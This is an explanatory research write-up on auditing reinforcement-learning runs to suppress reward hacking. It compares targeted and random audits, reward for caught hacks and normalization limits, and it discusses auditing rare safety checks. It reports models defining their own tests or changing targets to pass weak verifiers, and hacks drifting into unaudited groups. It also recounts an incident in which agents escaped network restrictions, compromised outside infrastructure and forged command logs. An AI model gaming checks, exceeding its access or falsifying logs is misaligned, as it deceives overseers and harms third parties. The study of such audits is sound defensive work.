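A developer who can audit only some attempts can get much better results by auditing the tasks on which the fewest attempts have passed than by choosing at random. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) almost eliminated reward hacking this way on a set of programming problems, within about ten training steps. Random audits with the same penalty and budget rule left it in 36 to 56 percent of attempts. The reward given to caught attempts mattered as much as which attempts were audited.

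In this study, an attempt that the weak verifier accepts earns a reward of a, and a well-formed attempt that it rejects earns a smaller reward, b. The strong verifier then audits some of the accepted attempts. An accepted attempt that would fail an audit is a hack, and if an audit catches it, its reward changes from a to c. The audit budget is a share of all accepted attempts, so the developer audits fewer attempts when the weak verifier accepts fewer.

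One of the two training environments uses problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The model, Qwen3-4B, can define its own test function, and the weak verifier runs it. A program that solves nothing can therefore pass. The strong verifier runs the real tests. In this environment, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5.

### What reward a caught hack should get

The obvious choice for c is b, the reward for an ordinary failure. Suppose four of the 16 attempts at a problem are hacks, the other 12 are honest failures, and an audit catches all four hacks. The next table shows the advantages before division by the standard deviation.

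| Reward for the hacks | Group mean | Advantage of a hack | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (ordinary failure reward) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected reward) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

With the ordinary failure reward, all 16 attempts earn the same, so the group has no effect on the update. The audit removes the push towards hacking but does not create a push away from it. The reflected reward, 2b − a, is as far below b as a is above it, so it exactly reverses every advantage in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the advantage of a hack from 2.25 to 1.68 but leaves the pattern the same.

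Giving a caught hack the ordinary failure reward discourages hacking more when the group also contains correct answers. In a group with four hacks, four correct answers and eight failures, a caught hack that earns this reward of 0.5 ends up 0.75 below the mean. But training still reinforces hacks in unaudited groups, so when the audit budget is limited, the penalties in audited groups must be large enough to outweigh that effect.

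Li and colleagues tested this by auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each training step. With the ordinary failure reward, 46 percent of attempts in the last ten steps were hacks, no better than with auditing eight random groups (42 percent). With the reflected reward, the figure was 0.04 percent. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Which groups to audit

A hack gains most when few other attempts at the same task pass. If k of the K attempts in a group pass and the rest earn b, the normalized advantage of each pass is

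√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

| Passes in a group of 16 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each pass | +3.75 | +1.68 | +0.97 | +0.56 | +0.25 | 0 |

The strong verifier has to examine every pass in an audited group, so groups with few passes also take less work to audit. Twelve examinations cover either three groups with four passes each or one group with 12. If all the passes are hacks, auditing the three groups reverses three times as much push towards hacking as auditing the one.

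The resulting rule is to sort the groups by their number of passes and audit whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. If the next group doesn't fit the remaining budget, the developer audits it with a probability set so that the expected amount of auditing matches the budget. Li and colleagues prove that this rule minimizes the total advantage of the hacks in a batch, among rules that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone, and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof requires that an examination be worth no more in a group with many passes than in a group with few. This could fail if the passes in groups with few passes were mostly honest successes on hard problems and the hacks were in other groups. The rule was the best of its kind in 123 of 144 comparisons on saved attempts and very close to the best in the rest.

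### Results on programming problems

Each LeetCode run in the next table started from a partly trained model that already hacked in about 24 percent of its attempts. Training lasted 40 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. The ranges cover two to four runs, and one run had no audits.

| Audit rule | Share of passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps |
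|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 53% |
| Random single passes | 33% | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| Random whole groups | 33% | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| Fewest passes first | 33% | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| Fewest passes first | 20% | −2.5 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Fewest passes first | 10% | −2.5 | 40–45% |
| Every pass | 100% | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| Every pass | 100% | −2.5 | 0% |

The random audits probably failed because they covered too few passes. If an audit catches a hack a third of the time and changes its reward from 3.5 to −2.5, the hack still earns about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. With the reflected reward, random audits would have to cover more than half of all passes to make hacking earn less than failing honestly. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes works with a smaller budget because the groups left unaudited are mainly those where a hack gains little.

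The targeted audits also found somewhat more hacks. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of their examinations found one, compared with 44 to 46 percent for random groups. Over the whole run, the targeted audits needed about half as many examinations, because passes became rarer once the hacks disappeared.

Targeted audits nearly eliminated hacking but did not make the model better at programming. On new problems, the model trained with them hacked in at most 0.3 percent of attempts, compared with 49 to 62 percent for the model trained with random group audits, yet both solved about the same number of problems. Attempts that would have passed by hacking mostly failed without it.

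The model can also define its own test function in a program that passes the real tests. An audit of results cannot detect this bad habit because the strong verifier accepts the program, so the habit still earns full reward on problems the model can solve. After random group audits, 84 to 95 percent of all attempts defined their own tests. With targeted audits and the reflected reward, under 0.4 percent did, although no audit penalized the habit in a correct program. Penalizing a habit where it does harm may therefore also remove it where it is harmless, if training contains enough of the harmful cases.

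Li and colleagues also used the total advantage of the hacks at the start of a run to predict whether the run would suppress hacking. If the audits made this total negative, hacking should disappear. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The size of the total was less informative. A more complicated rule, which could audit part of a group, made the total more negative than auditing the fewest passes first, but it left hacking at 48 percent, compared with 31 percent for the simpler rule.

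That comparison started from a later checkpoint, with a budget of 20 percent. Even the better rule left hacking in nearly a third of attempts, whereas the same budget had almost eliminated it from the earlier checkpoint. There was only one run of each kind, but the result suggests that a developer who starts auditing late needs a larger budget.

### Why a larger penalty does not replace audits

A developer with a small budget might try to make up for rare audits with a heavier penalty, as Becker's model of fines suggests. Division by the standard deviation limits this. Whatever the penalty, no attempt in a group of K can have a normalized advantage below

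−(K − 1) / √K

The limit is −3.75 for a group of 16 and −2.47 for a group of eight. The limit for eight is slightly less extreme than the −2.65 in the earlier examples because Li and colleagues divide by K − 1 instead of K when they calculate the standard deviation.

As the penalty on one caught attempt grows, that attempt's advantage approaches this limit, and the advantage of every other attempt approaches 1/√K, or +0.25 in a group of 16. The other attempts get this small positive advantage whether they are honest or are hacks that escaped the audit. In the group with four hacks and 12 failures, even an unlimited penalty discourages hacking on average only if each passing attempt has more than about a 23 percent chance of being audited.

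The experiments show the same limit. With a budget of 10 percent and a penalty reward of −11.5 instead of −2.5, hacking on the LeetCode problems fell to 2 percent about halfway through the run. It then rose to 10 percent by the end, and to 45 percent within ten more training steps.

A developer can avoid the limit by increasing the correction after the division. Li and colleagues multiplied the change that an audit made to a group's normalized advantages by 3.1. With a 10 percent budget, this reduced hacking to 0.04 percent and took 456 examinations, compared with 1,385 for the original rule with a 33 percent budget. This single run suggests that larger corrections can partly replace more frequent audits if the algorithm does not rescale them away.

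Leaving out the division also works in principle, because a heavy penalty then keeps its full effect. But rare, heavy penalties make each update noisier, and noise was harmful in the second environment.

### Corrections that are right on average

In the second environment, Countdown-Code, a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model writes both a solution and a test, and it can pass by changing the target in its own solution file. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a = 1.2, b = 0.2 and a budget of 28 percent.

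The researchers compared their rule with two corrections meant to match a full audit on average. One audits individual passes at random and divides the change in reward by the chance of an audit. A caught hack gets a reward of 1.2 − 2/0.28, or about −5.94, instead of the reflected −0.8. This correction matches a full audit on average only without division by the standard deviation. When the researchers added that division, hacking ended at 19 percent instead of 0.8 percent.

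The other correction, which Sakib and colleagues proposed in October 2026, audits whole groups and scales the advantages instead of the rewards. In a group of eight with four hacks and four failures, each hack has an advantage of +0.94 without an audit and −0.94 after a full one, a change of −1.87. Dividing this change by 0.28, the share of groups audited, gives −6.68, so a hack in an audited group has an advantage of about −5.75. Over many groups, the average is −0.94, the same as with a full audit, because 28 percent of the groups are at −5.75 and 72 percent are at +0.94. The scaling comes after the division by the standard deviation, so the limit on penalties does not apply.

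| Method in Countdown-Code | Examinations, first run | Hacks in the last ten steps, first run | Accuracy on new problems, compared with fewest passes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 1,403 | 0.1% | – |
| Random groups, unscaled penalty | 2,368 | 50.1% | 5.3 points lower (one run) |
| Random single passes, scaled reward | 1,341 | 0.8% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Random groups, scaled advantages | 1,429 | 2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
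| Every pass | 5,089 | 0.1% | between 2.2 points lower and 2.1 higher |

Both scaled corrections suppressed hacking but made the model worse at the task. The loss must come from the noise in the estimates and from how the audits were spread over the groups, because a full audit, whose average update both corrections aim to match, barely reduced task performance. When Li and colleagues used the scaled advantages but more often audited groups with few passes, accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to within about a point of the accuracy under their own rule. That was one run, and they had set the audit probabilities using 5,250 further examinations that did not count towards its budget.

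Scaling the advantages did not detectably reduce accuracy on the LeetCode problems. But accuracy there hardly changed even when half of all attempts were hacks, so the test could easily have missed a drop.

The projected correction of Moya and colleagues worked well on a small digit-replacement task with a quarter of accepted answers audited, but it did badly in Countdown-Code. Hacking rose to 65 percent with the correction and to 15 percent with a version that left out the projection. The method keeps the original reward for hacks, so each ordinary update still reinforces them. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Li and colleagues had to adapt the method after the original version made the model collapse within one step.

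A rule that used the strong verifier's answers to choose which groups to examine matched the results of "fewest passes first" with 648 examinations instead of 1,403. No developer could use this rule, since it needs the answers in advance, but it shows how many more examinations better targeting could save.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, in two environments, for 40 steps. They do not know whether hacking would return later. It was also practical to run their strong verifiers on every attempt, and they treated the verifiers as reliable. If a strong verifier missed some faults, training would push the model towards them.

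### Why another study found random audits just as good

In the experiment that held the expected fine constant, Wang and colleagues found that random and targeted audits improved answers by about the same amount per audit. This experiment differs from the LeetCode one in nearly every respect, so the results may not conflict, even though they seem to.

| | Chat experiment | LeetCode experiment |
|---|---|---|
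| Weak verifier | A reward model that gives continuous scores | Tests that the model can replace |
| Faults at the start | 10% of answers exceed the tolerance | 24% of attempts are hacks |
| Penalty | Grows with the fault, and is larger when audits are rarer | The same for every caught hack |
| Division by the standard deviation | No | Yes |
| Targeted audits examine | Answers that two reward models score differently | Tasks with few passes |
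| Main measure | How often judges prefer the trained model's answers | How often the model hacks |

The penalty probably explains most of the difference. Wang and colleagues chose a penalty large enough for the audit rate, and their algorithm preserved its size. The penalty in the random audits on the LeetCode problems could work only if the audits covered more than half of all passes. When Li and colleagues audited random groups but scaled the advantages, hacking fell to 0.8 percent with an audit budget of only 10 percent. Random selection can therefore work, but it needs a stronger correction.

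How targeted and random audits compare also depends on the measure. On the LeetCode problems, comparing accuracy alone would have shown little difference between them. In the chat experiment, targeted audits look better if one measures the fault itself, which is the share of the gain in the weak score that had no support in the strong score. That share fell from 41 to 5 percent with targeted audits, but only to 21 percent with random audits at a 5 percent rate and 11 percent at a 20 percent rate. Training partly optimized this measure in all the audited runs, so it probably exaggerates how much the answers improved.

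Extra audits brought diminishing gains in the chat experiment, so comparing the gain per audit favours the method that audits less. The targeted rule audited more answers than random auditing at a 5 percent rate did, and its win rate was 2.3 points higher, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 5.3. The experiment is therefore compatible with a real advantage for targeting.

It is unclear how much the choice of targeting criterion matters. Auditing answers on which two reward models disagree targets likely faults, whereas auditing groups with few passes targets faults that training would reinforce strongly. No study has tried both on the same task. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues favour groups with many passes because they want a precise estimate of the full-audit signal on recorded attempts. Reducing the noise in that estimate evidently requires different audits from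 those needed to change the behaviour of a model in training.

### Audit rules that an agent can learn

Any targeted rule leaves some attempts with little chance of an audit, and training can shift faults into those attempts. Wang and colleagues found a hint of this in a small cluster of answers just below their audit threshold. An agent can't aim for a pass count in the same way, because it doesn't see how the other attempts at its task turn out.

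But faults can still end up in groups with many passes. If a hack becomes so reliable that all 16 attempts in a group pass with it, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first leaves that group until last. Without an audit, all its advantages are zero, so training on it neither strengthens nor removes the hack. In LeetCode runs with the ordinary failure reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80 percent as hacking spread. The reflected reward prevented this by suppressing hacks before they spread. A developer could also reserve part of the audit budget for randomly chosen groups, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

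*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines a more serious response to audits, hiding the evidence. In their economic model, rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment and the agent cannot learn in advance which attempts the developer will audit. The developer writes the agent's objective and can therefore make the penalty as large as necessary. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make violations less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder. With stronger auditing, the violations that still happen are also better hidden.

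They apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to submit, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and looked for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. An outside investigation reported that some agents developed ways to make their command logs show actions they had not taken. An audit of safety checks relies on the same kind of log, so the developer has to keep the log where the agent cannot change it.

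### Auditing a step that matters once in 1,000 tasks

Nobody appears to have audited a safety check needed this rarely, so the requirements for such an audit have to be inferred from the results above. Suppose an agent deletes a storage volume in each task, and the backup is missing in one task out of 1,000. A training run with 640 tasks, the number of problems in each LeetCode run, would have only a 47 percent chance of including any task with a missing backup. If all 16 attempts at that task deleted the data without checking for a backup, an audit would penalize them all equally, and every advantage would still be zero.

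Auditing the log for the check itself is much easier, since an agent can skip the check whether or not the backup exists. The next table gives the number of audits, each on a different task, needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault.

| What the auditor looks for | How often the agent skips the check | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Always | 2,995 |
| Lost data | Half the time | 5,990 |
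| A skipped check | Half the time | 5 |
| A skipped check | Once in 100 attempts | 299 |

Pass counts are a poor guide to skipped checks. An agent that deletes without looking nearly always passes, and so do the other attempts at the same task, so auditing groups with the fewest passes first would leave these groups until last. That order would also gain little when faults are rare, according to a formula that Li and colleagues derive for undivided advantages. If a share η of all passes is faulty, independently of one another, an audit in a group with a single pass is worth 1/(1 − η) times as much as one in a group where every attempt passes. This ratio is 10 if 90 percent of passes are faulty, but only about 1.11 if 10 percent are.

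It is better to audit attempts that include the dangerous action. If one task in 20 involves a deletion, auditing only attempts that delete something finds skipped checks 20 times as fast as auditing at random. Even if the agent learned this rule, it could avoid an audit only by not deleting anything or by destroying the data in a way the rule doesn't cover, such as overwriting it.

The number of audits that training needs depends mainly on the algorithm. Suppose that half the attempts in each group make the check, that checking lowers the reward by 0.005, that every attempt otherwise passes, and that an audit deducts 1 for a skipped check. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, auditing one group in 200 makes the expected deduction for skipping equal to the reward lost by checking. Auditing one in 50 leaves a good margin, and in a run of 640 tasks that is about 13 groups,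 or roughly 200 attempts.

With the division, the developer would have to audit more than half of the groups, because an unaudited group pushes towards skipping the check as hard as an audited one pushes against it. The threshold of about a quarter in the earlier example applied to auditing single attempts, where one penalty changes the advantages of the whole group.

These numbers matter only if an audit is expensive. A short program can search every log for a command that lists the backups, so that check doesn't need sampling. Random audits make more sense for questions that take a person or an expensive model to answer, such as whether a manager's approval covers the records the agent deleted.
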